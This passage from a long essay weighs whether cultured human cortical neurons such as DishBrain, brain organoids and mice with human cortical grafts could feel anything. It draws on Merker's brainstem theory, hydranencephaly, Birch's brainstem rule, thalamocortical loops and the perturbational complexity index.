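Roger had lost both amygdalae and most of his insula and cingulate, but he still suffered in ice-cold water. His brainstem was largely intact, and some neuroscientists think that feeling begins there. They think the cortex makes experience richer and more detailed, but that an animal can feel something without it. If they are right, DishBrain lacks the tissue that feeling depends on, because it is made of cortical neurons and has no brainstem.

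Jaak Panksepp spent decades stimulating the brains of rats and traced fear, rage, playfulness and other basic emotions to circuits below the cortex. He argued that these circuits produce feelings as well as behaviour, because animals will work to switch the stimulation on or off. Antonio Damasio thinks feelings begin with the brainstem's record of the state of the body, though Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, notes that he also gives parts of the cortex an important role. Solms, whose theory of felt uncertainty was the basis for the worry about random pulses, also traces feelings to structures below the cortex. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, gives the most detailed account of how the upper brainstem might produce conscious experience.

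### Merker's theory

Merker, like Solms, starts from the competition between an animal's needs, but adds that the best choice also depends on the animal's surroundings and its body's position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rat's thirst scores 8 and its hunger 6. The rat is facing the food, so we subtract 1 for the effort of reaching it, and 4 for the effort of turning round to reach the water. Food now scores 5 and water 4, so food is the better choice even though thirst is the stronger need. If the rat were facing the water, the deductions would swap, and water would score 7 and food 2. A brain that ranked needs without taking the body's position into account would choose water in both cases.

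Merker calls this three-way dependence the selection triangle. He argues that the brain can choose efficiently only if it brings information about needs, targets and actions together in a common form, and that vertebrates do this at the top of the brainstem. The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, contains maps of sight, sound and touch stacked in layers, so that a flash and a rustle from the same direction affect neighbouring cells. It receives information about needs from the hypothalamus and from the periaqueductal grey just beneath it, and information about possible actions from the basal ganglia, deep structures that help to select movements.

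According to Merker, the result is a simple model of a body in a world, seen from a point behind the eyes and biased by whatever the animal needs most. He thinks consciousness consists in having such a model. In mammals, the cortex supplies much of the model's detail, but it can influence movement only through the narrow top of the brainstem, because no neurons above that point drive muscles directly.

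Breathing illustrates the idea. People rarely notice it until they run short of air, and then they panic. Merker argues this is because the body can normally adjust breathing by itself, but a blocked airway may require the person to act on their surroundings. The need for air then has to compete with other needs for control of the body, and it enters consciousness as a feeling of suffocation.

The theory explains why a model of this kind would be useful and why it would share some of the structure of experience, with objects arranged around a point of view, but not why having the model should feel like anything. Merker therefore needs evidence that creatures with a working upper brainstem but no cortex have feelings.

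### The reticular formation and the periaqueductal grey

The reticular formation is a loose network of neurons that runs up the core of the brainstem. In 1949 Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun showed that stimulating it in cats replaced the slow waves of a sleeping cortex with the fast, irregular activity of a waking one. Damage to it can leave an animal drowsy or comatose. In 2016 David Fischer and colleagues compared 12 patients whose brainstem injuries had caused a coma with 24 whose injuries had not. In ten of the 12 coma patients, but only one of the other 24, the injury extended into the same small area of the upper pons, the part of the brainstem just below the midbrain.

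These findings show that people need the reticular formation to be awake, but we would expect the same findings if it only kept the cortex active.

The periaqueductal grey surrounds a narrow, fluid-filled canal through the midbrain. It coordinates behaviours including freezing, fleeing, attacking, mating and crying out. Surgeons have stimulated this area in awake patients, often while treating severe pain. Blaine Nashold and colleagues reported in 1969 that some patients became frightened. In a 1978 report by Keiji Amano and colleagues, a patient described being chased and trying to escape. Yoshio Hosobuchi and colleagues found in 1977 that stimulation in and around the same region could also relieve persistent pain, based on six patients.

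Stimulating the periaqueductal grey can terrify a patient at one site and make them more comfortable at another, so it must do more than keep the cortex awake. But this does not show that its activity is part of the feeling. Stimulating a nociceptor in the skin also produces a specific feeling, and hardly anyone thinks the pain is in the nociceptor. The periaqueductal grey may likewise send a signal that becomes fear only when it reaches the cortex. All these patients had a cortex, and they needed it to describe what they felt. The reports also come from few people, and the current may have spread to neighbouring tissue.

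### Rats without a cortex

Merker, relying mainly on work by Ian Whishaw, reports that rats whose cortex has been removed can still groom, swim, climb, defend themselves and sleep in normal postures. Both males and females can mate with normal partners, and females whose cortex was removed soon after birth can raise pups. The rats do as well as intact ones on a number of learning tests. They lose some skilled movements, and parts of their mating and maternal behaviour are missing or clumsy.

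In 1994 Panksepp and colleagues found that young rats without a cortex still invited one another to play-fight, although they pinned each other down less often. Panksepp later described a class in which 16 students each watched a normal rat and one without a cortex for two hours. Twelve mistook the rat without a cortex for the normal one, apparently because it was livelier.

The forum post *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* notes that writers have used evidence from these rats to argue both that consciousness is widespread among animals and that it is rare. If play is good evidence of feeling, rats without a cortex probably feel, and so may many animals that never had one. But if feeling requires a cortex, these rats play without feeling anything, so play is poor evidence of feeling even in normal rats.

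### Children born with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, most of the cerebral hemispheres are destroyed before birth, often by a stroke, and fluid fills the space. Doctors have routinely classed children with this condition as vegetative, meaning awake at times but thought to be unaware. In 1999, Alan Shewmon and colleagues described four children with little or no cortex who did not fit that label. The children could tell familiar people from strangers and showed preferences in music.

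Merker joined an internet group for the children's parents and carers in February 2003. He read more than 26,000 messages and saved about 1,200 with informative observations. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, whose children were aged ten months to five years, and recorded four hours of video. He saw children smile and laugh, and cry or arch their backs when something upset them. They responded differently to familiar adults and preferred certain toys and tunes. Some kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or pressed switches to start a toy, with apparent pleasure.

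This is valuable evidence about children who are rarely studied, but it did not come from a controlled study. Parents who join such a group may have unusually responsive children, and Merker chose which messages to keep. He also relies on parents' reports that their children have absence seizures, which are brief lapses in awareness, reasoning that a child must be aware in order to lose awareness. But parents can observe only a lapse in responsiveness, which would look the same whether or not the child had been aware before it.

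Most of these children also have some cortex left. Merker replies that it is often scarred or disconnected, and usually in the wrong place to explain what the children do. Parts of the visual cortex often survive and the auditory cortex rarely does, yet the children generally hear better than they see. This is a good argument that the brainstem guides their responses to sound, but a weaker one that it produces their feelings, because strips of cortex near the midline, including some at the front, can also survive and might contribute to feeling without processing sound.

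In 1926, Eduard Gamper described a girl who had no nervous tissue above the thalamus, and whose thalamus did not work. She could smile, and she had no surviving cortex that could explain it. But newborn babies also smile in their sleep, so a smile alone is poor evidence of pleasure.

Adults who lose most of the cortex on both sides usually enter a vegetative state, which seems to count against Merker's view. Shewmon and colleagues suggested that a brainstem deprived of a cortex from the start may develop abilities it would not otherwise have. If so, the children's abilities are weaker evidence of what the brainstem contributes in everyone else. Merker thinks the difference can be explained without such reorganisation. In his view, sudden damage to the cortex also disrupts the brainstem structures that normally receive signals from it.

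He supports this with an experiment on cats that James Sprague published in 1966. Removing the visual areas on one side of the brain left a cat apparently blind to everything on the opposite side. When Sprague then removed the superior colliculus on the undamaged side, the cat could again turn towards things in the "blind" half of its view. The first operation had upset the balance between the two colliculi, and the second partly restored it. So some of what looks like lost cortical function can be a disturbance in the midbrain. It is unclear whether this explains the vegetative state in adults, because no comparable operation has restored awareness in a person who lacks most of the cortex.

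*Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007), a reply to Merker, objects that nothing the children or rats do seems to require reflective consciousness. Merker can accept this, because a baby can feel pain without reflecting on it. A more serious difficulty is that their behaviour may not require any experience at all, as learning in a severed spinal cord apparently does not. But the spinal cord made only one adjustment to one kind of shock, whereas the children respond to people, music and toys with what look like fitting emotions. These responses are reason enough to give the children pain relief during medical procedures, though Merker reports that some doctors are surprised by the request. The responses do not establish that feeling arises in the midbrain.

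### What each possibility means for a neuron culture

| Role of the upper brainstem | A culture of cortical cells | What would make feeling more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Its activity is part of what feeling consists in | The wrong tissue, however large | Adding organised, working midbrain tissue |
| It performs a function that feeling requires | Lacks the function, as far as anyone knows | Any circuit that performed the function |
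| It only switches the cortex on | Possibly the right tissue, in the wrong state | Chemicals or pulses that put the cells in a waking state |

If Merker is right, the number of neurons makes no difference. He thinks a jellyfish lacks experience because its nerve net lacks the necessary arrangement, not because the net is too simple. On his view, a billion cortical neurons without that arrangement would be no closer to having experience than DishBrain's 800,000 cells.

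If the brainstem only enables feeling, there is already some sign that it can be replaced. Valérie Hinard and colleagues reported in 2012 that mouse cortical cultures normally fire in bursts separated by pauses, much like cortex in deep sleep. Adding a mixture of signalling chemicals associated with waking temporarily made the firing more continuous. Chemicals could therefore supply part of what the brainstem provides, and regular electrical stimulation might supply some of it too. The culture would then resemble an awake cortex in one respect, but it would still lack a real cortex's layers and long-range connections.

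### Insects, and whether anatomy matters

In 2016 Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued that insects probably have experience, even though insects have neither a cortex nor a vertebrate midbrain. They accepted Merker's view that the vertebrate midbrain produces experience by modelling the moving animal in its surroundings. They pointed out that structures in the insect brain, including the central complex, seem to build a similar model, combining information about position, surroundings and needs to determine where the insect goes. If this function is what matters, an insect can have experience without the vertebrate anatomy.

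Barron and Klein did not extend this to every animal with neurons. Hungry ants and bees head for places where they found food before. A hungry nematode worm moves around more, but there is no good evidence that it heads for such places.

Merker had contrasted insects with vertebrates. An ant's body can survive without its brain and, with suitable stimulation, carry out many complex actions, so an ant's brain is less clearly in control than a vertebrate's. But he added that a brainless ant acts without taking account of anything at a distance. Taking account of distant things requires the model that Barron and Klein describe, so the example is compatible with their argument. Edelman (2007), in *Consciousness without corticocentrism*, also puts function before matching anatomy, but differs about which function matters. He thinks complex interactions like those between thalamus and cortex were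 central to the appearance of consciousness.

A cortical culture could in principle meet Barron and Klein's test, but DishBrain falls far short. It received signals about one object, chose between up and down, and had no competing needs to balance. The cultures that steered an agent towards food on a grid had three possible moves and one goal. A stronger candidate would be a culture that steered a robot among several places, kept track of where it was, and balanced a low battery against the risk of damage. The culture itself would have to do the balancing, because receiving the result from software as pulses would not make it a stronger candidate.

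This test may be too easy to pass. Some robot vacuum cleaners map a room, monitor their batteries and decide when to stop cleaning and return to the charger. Few people think these machines feel something like hunger when their batteries are low. Anyone who relies on function must either accept that such a machine might feel something or explain what the insect does that the machine does not. Barron and Klein's argument is a good reason not to dismiss a system only because it lacks a midbrain, but showing that a system does feel would require a more exact account of the function.

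### Birch's brainstem rule

Birch proposes a rule for when to take possible sentience seriously that doesn't require settling this dispute first. An organoid is a sentience candidate if it has a working brainstem, including the midbrain, that "regulates arousal and leads to sleep-wake cycles". The organoid may develop its own brainstem or grow nerve connections into another, such as one taken from an animal. An artificial system that did the same job would also count.

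If an organoid met the rule, sentience would be a realistic enough possibility for people to start considering precautions, though this would not show that the organoid was sentient. Failing to meet the rule would not rule out sentience either, because Birch allows that other theories may give other reasons for concern.

He notes that researchers who disagree about almost everything else agree that a person whose brainstem has permanently stopped working is not sentient. Some think the midbrain produces feeling, and others compare the brainstem to a computer's power cable. He takes this agreement to explain why the organoids of 2024, which had no working brainstem, were not sentience candidates. If an organoid did have one, this explanation would no longer apply, and the organoid would probably be sentient on the theories of Merker, Panksepp and Solms.

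Birch also argues from consistency. He regards people with hydranencephaly as sentience candidates because their midbrains work, and an organoid with the same mechanisms would be internally similar. He thinks the organoid's lack of a body should not settle the matter. We know that destroying the brainstem ends sentience in a living person, but we do not know whether removing the body while keeping the brainstem working would also end it.

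Researchers agree that a human needs a brainstem in order to feel, but only some think a brainstem is enough. Someone who thinks feeling arises in the cortex has no reason to worry about a brainstem organoid on its own, because on that view the brainstem only enables the cortex to produce feeling. Birch can reply that one credible theory is enough to make something a candidate. That is a reasonable standard for precaution, but it means the rule rests mainly on the midbrain theories and not on the wider consensus that a brainstem is necessary.

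Birch (2025) summarised his general approach in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, and the journal *Animal Sentience* published 21 responses. In one, Charlotte Gauvry and Nurida Boddenberg (2026) ask how inclusive the brainstem rule is. In another, Daniel West considers how to proceed without the scientific agreement that Birch relies on.

Sleep-wake cycles are an imperfect test for experience. People in a vegetative state have them, though doctors usually believe that most of these patients are unaware. An organoid might also have a working colliculus and periaqueductal grey, the parts that matter most in Merker's theory, but no regular sleep-wake cycle. It would not satisfy the rule as worded, but on Merker's theory there would be more reason to worry about it than about an organoid that merely alternated between activity and rest.

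Artificial brainstems raise a practical problem for makers of biological computers, because the rule could apply to a device with no brainstem cells. Birch has in mind something that regulates tissue as a brainstem would, which presumably means responding to the state of the cells and changing how they react to other signals. Software on a closed-loop chip could be written to do this. A timer that stimulated a culture only by day would produce a daily cycle, but the culture would just be following the timer.

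### Brainstem and multi-region organoids

In December 2024, Jackson wrote in *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* that nobody yet knew whether an organoid with a brainstem was possible. Seven months later, Annie Kathuria's group at Johns Hopkins reported the blueberry-sized assembloid described earlier, which joined brainstem tissue to other kinds. According to the university's announcement, it had six to seven million neurons and about 80% of the cell types found early in human brain development, and was comparable to a brain about 40 days after conception. The laboratory also grows brainstem organoids on their own, which Undark describes as about a millimetre wide at a month old.

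These organoids contain some of the right kinds of cell, which is an advance on DishBrain, but the rule requires a working brainstem. The announced results covered cell types, connections and electrical activity, but not control of arousal or a sleep-wake cycle. Such a cycle is unlikely at the tissue's age, since human fetuses show recognisable sleep states only in roughly the last third of pregnancy. The assembloid is therefore closer to Birch's threshold than any purely cortical culture, but there is no evidence that it has crossed that threshold.

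Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, think multi-region organoids deserve attention first, for a different reason. Some theories of consciousness require tissue that combines information or broadcasts it widely, and an organoid that models a single region, such as the brainstem, may lack the connections to do this. Merker's theory also gives more reason for concern about multi-region organoids than about brainstem-only ones, because the midbrain must receive signals about surroundings, needs and actions to combine them.

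A laboratory could also meet the rule by using an animal's brainstem. In 2019 Stefano Giandomenico and colleagues placed brain organoids beside pieces of mouse spinal cord with muscle attached. The organoids grew fibres into the cord and made the muscle contract. Birch imagines a similar experiment with a whole living mouse brainstem, which would have mature circuits for sleep, waking and defence. This might produce a sentience candidate much sooner than growing an organoid with its own brainstem would.

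To test whether the brainstem part of an assembloid works, researchers could record from the cortical part for several days while briefly silencing the brainstem part. Alternating bursts and quiet would not be enough evidence, since cortical cells produce these by themselves. If the brainstem tissue were regulating arousal, silencing it should shift the cortical tissue from a waking pattern to a sleeping one, and a test pulse should then have a different effect than it did before. Researchers who grow brainstem tissue would have reason to run this test routinely, because Kathuria's first brainstem organoids were an accident and a working brainstem might also arise by accident.

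## The cortex and its connections with the thalamus

DishBrain has no midbrain, so Merker's theory gives little reason to think it feels anything. But many other neuroscientists think that experience arises in the cortex, and DishBrain is made of cortical neurons. How much this matters depends on whether the cortex's role in experience comes from its type of cells or from how they are connected to one another and to the thalamus.

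### Why many researchers look to the cortex

Damage to a small area of the cortex can remove one kind of experience and leave the rest. In 1983 Josef Zihl and colleagues described L.M., a woman with damage towards the back of the cortex on both sides. She could see objects but not their movement. Tea looked frozen as she poured it, so she didn't know when to stop. Stimulating the cortex can also alter an experience. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated a face-responsive area of a patient's cortex while the patient was looking at a doctor. The patient said the doctor had turned into somebody else.

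In both cases a change in the cortex changed what the person experienced, which suggests that such experiences consist partly of cortical activity. *Brain organoids, consciousness, ethics and moral status* (Jeziorski, Brandt and colleagues, 2023) concludes that specific kinds of cortical activity seem to be enough for consciousness if the necessary background conditions, including the brainstem and the thalamus, are in place.

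Merker can accept all these cases because he thinks the cortex adds detail to experiences that arise below it. L.M. could still hear, think and see stationary objects. Her case shows what the cortex contributes, but not whether a person without a cortex would feel anything.

### Layers and loops

The human cortex has six layers and is about two to four millimetres thick. Signals from the thalamus arrive mainly in layer 4. Neurons in layers 2 and 3 send fibres to other areas of the cortex. Those in layer 5 send fibres to the brainstem, the spinal cord and parts of the thalamus, and many in layer 6 send fibres back to the thalamus.

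In vision, for example, signals from the eyes travel through one part of the thalamus to layer 4 of the primary visual cortex. Layer 6 sends signals back to the same part of the thalamus, where more of the synapses come from the cortex than from the eyes. Other parts of the thalamus carry signals from one cortical area to another. Activity can therefore circulate between distant areas directly or through the thalamus. The global workspace, recurrent processing and integrated information theories of consciousness give different reasons why such connections matter, but according to all three, a particular type of cell is not enough for consciousness.

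The layers also affect what a single neuron can do. A large layer 5 neuron has its cell body deep in the cortex and a long dendrite that reaches almost to the surface, where it receives signals from other cortical areas and from the thalamus. In 2020 Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum stimulated the upper ends of these dendrites in mice. The stimulation strongly affected the cell bodies in awake mice but had little effect in anaesthetised ones. A flat culture has no deep and surface layers to separate a neuron's inputs in this way.

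Researchers disagree about whether the thalamus only makes experience possible or whether its activity is part of the experience itself. Michelle Redinbaugh and colleagues reported in 2020 that stimulating one part of the thalamus could rouse anaesthetised macaques, and that the effect faded when the stimulation stopped. The same would happen if the thalamus only switched the cortex on, so the result does not settle the disagreement. Signals from the nose reach the cortex without first passing through the thalamus. But the cortical areas for smell also exchange signals with the thalamus, so people may still need those loops to experience a smell.

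### The cell type without the architecture

In *Development and function of human cerebral cortex neural networks*, most of the cultured neurons at an early stage were of types that belong in layers 5 and 6 of the cortex and would normally connect with the spinal cord or thalamus. The dish contained neither, so the neurons formed working synapses only with one another.

| System | Layers | Connections between distant cortical areas | Loops with the thalamus |
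|---|---|---|---|
| Flat cortical culture | None | None | None |
| Cortical organoid | Rough and immature | None | None |
| Fused cortex and thalamus organoids | Rough and immature | None | Some fibres in both directions |
| Slice of adult human cortex | Mature | Almost all cut | Cut |
| Surgically disconnected hemisphere | Mature | Many intact within the hemisphere | Cut |

Brain slices help separate the contribution of the cortical layers from that of long-range connections. Joseph, Vasilikos and colleagues (2025), in *Human brain slice cultures*, describe slices that survive for days to weeks. They consider these slices highly unlikely to be conscious, because the slices lack long-range connections, loops with the thalamus and the brainstem's arousal systems.

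A slice of this kind was once part of a conscious person's brain. Anyone who thinks DishBrain might feel something just because it contains human cortical neurons should worry at least as much about slices, which have the same type of cell in a more natural arrangement. People rarely worry about slices, perhaps because slices haven't been trained to play Pong as DishBrain was.

Laboratories can already grow some of the missing connections. Jeziorski and colleagues describe a fused organoid in which cortical and thalamic tissue send fibres to each other, though they say it is far from reproducing the connections in a living brain. The Stanford pain assembloid also joined thalamic to cortical tissue. The lack of a thalamus is therefore a reason to doubt that DishBrain has morally relevant experience, but it does not apply to every culture.

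### What the cerebellum shows about number

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, while the cortex has about 16 billion. Yet people can be conscious without a cerebellum. In 2015 Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman who had been born without one. She did not walk until she was seven and still had slurred speech and an unsteady gait, but she could describe her symptoms and had a husband and daughter.

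The wiring may explain this. Signals pass through the cerebellum mostly in one direction, along many similar circuits that interact little. Cortical neurons excite one another both within and between areas, so activity in one part of the cortex can affect activity almost anywhere else in it.

People born without a cerebellum are conscious, though their brains may have developed unusually. Adults who lose large parts of the cerebellum also remain conscious. Some become emotionally flat or have trouble planning, so the cerebellum probably influences experience. None of these patients could report whether a cerebellum has some experience of its own, just as a patient could not report whether a severed spinal cord does. But the cases show that a brain can lack tens of billions of neurons and still have experience.

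### A test that measures complexity

Doctors sometimes need to know whether a patient who cannot respond is conscious. Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* explains that a conscious brain responds to a pulse with more complex activity than an unconscious one. In 2013, Adenauer Casali and colleagues turned this difference into a score, the perturbational complexity index.

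1. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse into the cortex, and researchers repeat this many times.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record the response over the next third of a second or so. Averaging the recordings removes most of the activity that the pulse did not cause.
3. Software estimates where in the cortex the response occurred and makes a grid, with a row for each place and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if the activity was significantly different from its level before the pulse, and 0 if it was not.
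4. A compression program, like those that shrink computer files, counts the distinct patterns it needs to rebuild the grid.
5. The researchers adjust the count for the size of the grid and the proportion of 1s.

A common compression method needs only three patterns for the sequence 0101010101010101, because after the first two digits it can copy what came before. It needs six for 0001101001000101, which has the same length. The final score is

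PCI = (*c* × log₂ *L*) / (*L* × *H*)

where *c* is the number of patterns, *L* the number of entries in the grid and *H* their entropy. The entropy formula is the one used earlier for spikes, but *p* is now the proportion of 1s. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grid has 2²⁰ entries (about a million) and that a quarter of them are 1s, so that *H* is 0.81. If the program needs 10,000 patterns, the score is 0.24, and if it needs 20,000, the score is 0.47.

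The score is low if the response stays in one small area, or if it spreads widely but is the same in every area. A brain scores highly only if its areas affect one another but respond differently, as one would expect from working loops between specialised areas.

Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set the threshold in 2016, using 150 people who were either healthy or had brain injuries but could communicate. A score of 0.31 separated all the conscious cases from all the unconscious ones. The conscious cases included people who were dreaming or under the anaesthetic ketamine. These people could not respond at the time but described experiences afterwards, so the index seems to track experience and not just responsiveness. The team then tested patients who could not communicate. The index was above the threshold in 36 of 38 who showed minimal signs of awareness. It was also above the threshold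 in nine of 43 whom doctors considered vegetative, so those nine may have been conscious even though they could not report it.

### Why 0.31 means nothing in a dish

Researchers could send a pulse into a neuron culture, then record and compress the response in the same way, but they could not compare the result with 0.31. A scalp electrode picks up the combined activity of a huge number of neurons, while an electrode on a chip picks up only a few. Moving the electrodes closer together or recording for longer could also change the score, even if the cells behaved the same way.

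The threshold also depends on people's reports of their experiences, which no culture can provide. Owen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids*, compare organoids with unresponsive patients, but point out that the patients once communicated and acted intentionally. We know that a patient's brain has been conscious, even if we don't know whether it is now, but we don't know whether cultured tissue is ever conscious. Outside a brain, high complexity may be very weak evidence of consciousness, since a short program that answered each pulse with the same irregular string of 0s and 1s could score highly.

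Comparing a tissue with itself under different conditions is more informative. In 2018 Mattia D'Andola and colleagues used a version of the index on slices of ferret cortex, which alternate between activity and silence much as the cortex does in deep sleep. Chemicals that reduced this alternation made the slices' responses more complex. A similar experiment on a culture could show that its activity had become more like that of a waking cortex, but not that the culture was conscious.

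### Organoid rhythms and preterm infants

*Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids* (Trujillo, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes weekly recordings from cortical organoids over ten months. At about two months, an organoid's neurons fired together in a short burst roughly every 20 seconds and were mostly quiet in between. By six months each burst contained faster waves, two or three a second, and after that the bursts became less regular. The brains of preterm infants also alternate between bursts and quiet, so the team checked whether the two patterns changed with age in similar ways.

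The researchers used scalp recordings from 39 preterm infants, made between 24 and 38 weeks after the start of the mother's last period. They kept 12 of the 23 measurements for each recording, mostly the timing and length of bursts, because differences between infants and organoids, such as the infants' skulls, would make many of the others misleading. They trained a model to estimate an infant's age from these 12 measurements, then applied it unchanged to the organoids. Its estimates were poor for organoids younger than 25 weeks, but for older ones the average estimate followed their real age fairly closely.

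A model trained only on infants will give an age to anything, so its estimates could rise as organoids age even if organoids develop very differently from infants. The team's controls partly answer this objection, because the estimates did not significantly follow the age of flat cultures of human neurons, mouse neurons or cells from human fetal brains. The organoids therefore seem to share some developmental changes with infants that flat cultures, including DishBrain's type, may lack.

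The match was incomplete, however, as some features, such as the typical length of a burst, differed between organoids and infants and changed differently with age. Lavazza (2021), in *'Consciousnessoids'*, overstates the result when he writes that the software found no significant differences between organoid and infant patterns. The model estimated ages and did not test for differences. But he also says that the match does not mean organoids have the same experiences as infants, and Trujillo and colleagues do not claim that the two kinds of tissue are functionally equivalent.

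Similar rhythms can also have different causes. In 2007 Mathieu Milh and colleagues found that bursts in preterm infants often follow twitches of the hands and feet, and organoids have no limbs. *Self-Organized Synchronous Calcium Transients in a Cultured Human Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Ozaki and colleagues, 2019) reports that cells separated from organoids formed new networks with synchronised activity. Synchrony therefore requires neither the layout of the original tissue nor loops with a thalamus.

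Even a perfect match would be weak evidence of experience. An adult brain under deep anaesthesia can alternate between bursts of activity and silence, and Scientific American reports that some researchers do not think the activity of a preterm infant's brain is complex enough to count as conscious.

The 2019 study led to a conference in San Diego that October and eventually to the paper by Jeziorski and colleagues, including Alysson Muotri, whose laboratory grew the organoids. They defend the comparison with infants by arguing that it used timing measurements that the skull should not distort. According to Scientific American, the paper was late partly because several authors could not agree on the basic requirements for consciousness.

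Organoids have become more complex since then. *GABAergic interneuron diversity and organization* describes how researchers fused cortical organoids with others that supplied inhibitory neurons, which make their neighbours less likely to fire. The fused organoids had complex rhythms that purely cortical ones lacked. Tangermann (2026), in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter*, reports that Paola Arlotta and her colleagues kept organoids for five years, during which their genetic markers continued to change in line with their age. But *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, a recent review, still describes organoids' network activity as immature and simplified, and keeping an organoid for longer doesn't give it a thalamus.

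### Islands of awareness

In 2020 the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether there could be "islands of awareness", meaning experience in a system that receives nothing from the outside world or a body and cannot act on either. They discussed organoids, brains kept alive outside the body, and parts of the brain that surgeons have disconnected from the rest. Dreams show that people can have vivid experiences while sensing and doing very little. But a dreamer's brain has had years of contact with the world, and its cortex and thalamus are still connected.

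The chip connects DishBrain to a game, so DishBrain is not strictly an island. It is more connected to its surroundings than most organoids, but less well organised internally. Islands of awareness are relevant because they may show whether good internal organisation is enough for awareness.

In 2019, Nenad Sestan's group at Yale University came closest to a working whole brain outside a body when it restored some cell functions in the brains of pigs killed hours earlier. Scientific American reports that the researchers used drugs to prevent brain-wide activity. When they saw what looked like coordinated electrical activity in one brain, they stopped the project at once. A specialist concluded that the pattern was not consistent with consciousness, but the researchers anaesthetised the brains anyway. Their caution made sense because a pig's brain has the layers, loops and brainstem that organoids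 lack, which had all worked together in a living animal.

Disconnected hemispheres provide better evidence about the cortex by itself. To stop severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the connections between most of one cerebral hemisphere and the rest of the brain, but leave the hemisphere in place with its blood supply. After the surgery, the patient is still awake and talks using the other hemisphere. If the isolated side had experiences, the patient could not know.

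In 2025 Michele Colombo and colleagues examined recordings from ten children before and after this operation. While the children were awake, the isolated cortex produced large, slow waves, fewer than two a second, like those of deep sleep. The waves were still present months or years after the operation. So even a mature human cortex that keeps its layers and many of its long-range connections appears to settle into a sleep-like state without signals from the structures below it.

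These waves don't prove that the isolated cortex has no experience, because people woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams. The tissue had also caused severe epilepsy, and only ten patients were studied. Still, if billions of well-organised neurons don't stay in a waking state by themselves, DishBrain's 800,000 disorganised ones are less likely to. We can't tell from this finding whether the missing signals only keep the cortex awake or are themselves part of experience. If they only keep it awake, a disconnected hemisphere that was somehow woken would be a much more serious candidate for experience than DishBrain.

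### Mice with human cortical tissue

An organoid inside an animal can receive sensory signals. Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022), in *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, placed human organoids in the cortex of newborn rats. The rats' thalamus formed connections with the human tissue, and moving a rat's whiskers could make human neurons fire.

However, human neurons mature about 20 times more slowly than rodent neurons. Live Science's *Scientists shrank mice's brains and replaced the missing tissue with human 'organoids'* explains that the host's neurons form connections first and leave the human cells little room. In September 2026, Kaganovsky and colleagues, from the same Stanford laboratory, reported a way round this. They engineered mice that never developed most of the cortex or the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, and had only about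 half the usual amount of brain tissue. Soon after the mice were born, the researchers put four human cortical organoids into the empty space.

About three months later, human tissue made up more than 90% of the volume of the animals' cortex, according to International Business Times' *Stanford Scientists Create 'Xenocortical' Mice With Human Brain Tissue*. Some fibres from the human tissue reached the spinal cord in the neck, and mouse neurons grew connections into the human tissue.

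NEPM's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) reports that mice without a graft moved well but did poorly on memory tasks, while those with a graft did better on these tasks and interacted more successfully with other mice. The graft might have helped in other ways, such as by supporting the development of the surrounding mouse tissue, so these results don't necessarily mean that the human neurons processed memories. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich says that the connections are well documented anatomically but not functionally, and that the graft's activity still resembles that of developing tissue. Temporarily silencing the graft would be a good test, because a mouse that relied on the human neurons should then get worse at the tasks.

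The mice still have a brainstem, and with it the arousal system that isolated tissue lacks. They sleep, wake, eat and move around. Since they may well have feelings already, the graft raises the question of how it might change those feelings, and also whether the organoid itself could feel, as it would in a dish. The answer depends on the theory of feeling.

| If feeling requires | Organoid in a dish | Mouse without most of its cortex | The same mouse with a graft |
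|---|---|---|---|
| A working midbrain | Very unlikely to feel | Likely to feel | Likely to feel, perhaps in a different way |
| Working loops between cortex and thalamus | Very unlikely to feel | May have lost much of its feeling | May have regained some of it |

On the second view, the graft could restore some of an animal's capacity to suffer, even though the same tissue would be very unlikely to feel anything in a dish.

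The animals' behaviour cannot easily settle which view is right. Lavazza (2026) notes in *When sentience becomes a moving target* that normal mice, mice without most of their cortex and mice with grafts all withdrew similarly from heat and touch. But withdrawal can occur without felt pain, as reflexes below a severed spinal cord suggest. He also reports Nita Farahany and Anil Seth's observation that the mice with grafts spent less time than the other two groups in the centre of a dark chamber, which researchers usually treat as a possible sign of anxiety. If the mice were anxious, the feeling could have arisen in the human tissue, in their own brains or in the two working together. Lavazza warns that a graft might also leave an animal able to suffer but change how it shows distress, so a mouse that behaves normally might still be suffering.

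## Neuromodulators, hormones and the lack of a body

Unlike a culture on a chip, the mice with human grafts still have a body and a working brainstem. The brainstem releases chemicals that change how the rest of the brain responds, and the body sends hormones back to the brain. A culture has no such supply of its own, but the presence or absence of these chemicals is only weak evidence about whether it can feel. Popular accounts often treat dopamine, adrenaline and cortisol as if they were feelings, and one company has given organoids dopamine as a "reward". A stronger reason to doubt that a culture can feel is that it has no body for its activity to regulate.

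### Four chemicals that change how the cortex works

Most fast signals between cortical neurons use glutamate, which excites the receiving cell, or GABA, which inhibits it. Neuromodulators usually act more slowly and change how a neuron responds to the fast signals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron normally needs ten simultaneous glutamate signals to fire, and that noradrenaline lowers this to seven. Eight signals would then make it fire in an alert animal but not in a drowsy one.

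| Neuromodulator | Main source of the cortex's supply | Some of its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Ventral tegmental area and substantia nigra, in the midbrain | Signals rewards that are better than expected, and motivates effort |
| Noradrenaline | Locus coeruleus, in the pons | Raises alertness, especially to sudden or threatening events |
| Serotonin | Raphe nuclei, along the midline of the brainstem | Influences mood, sleep and appetite |
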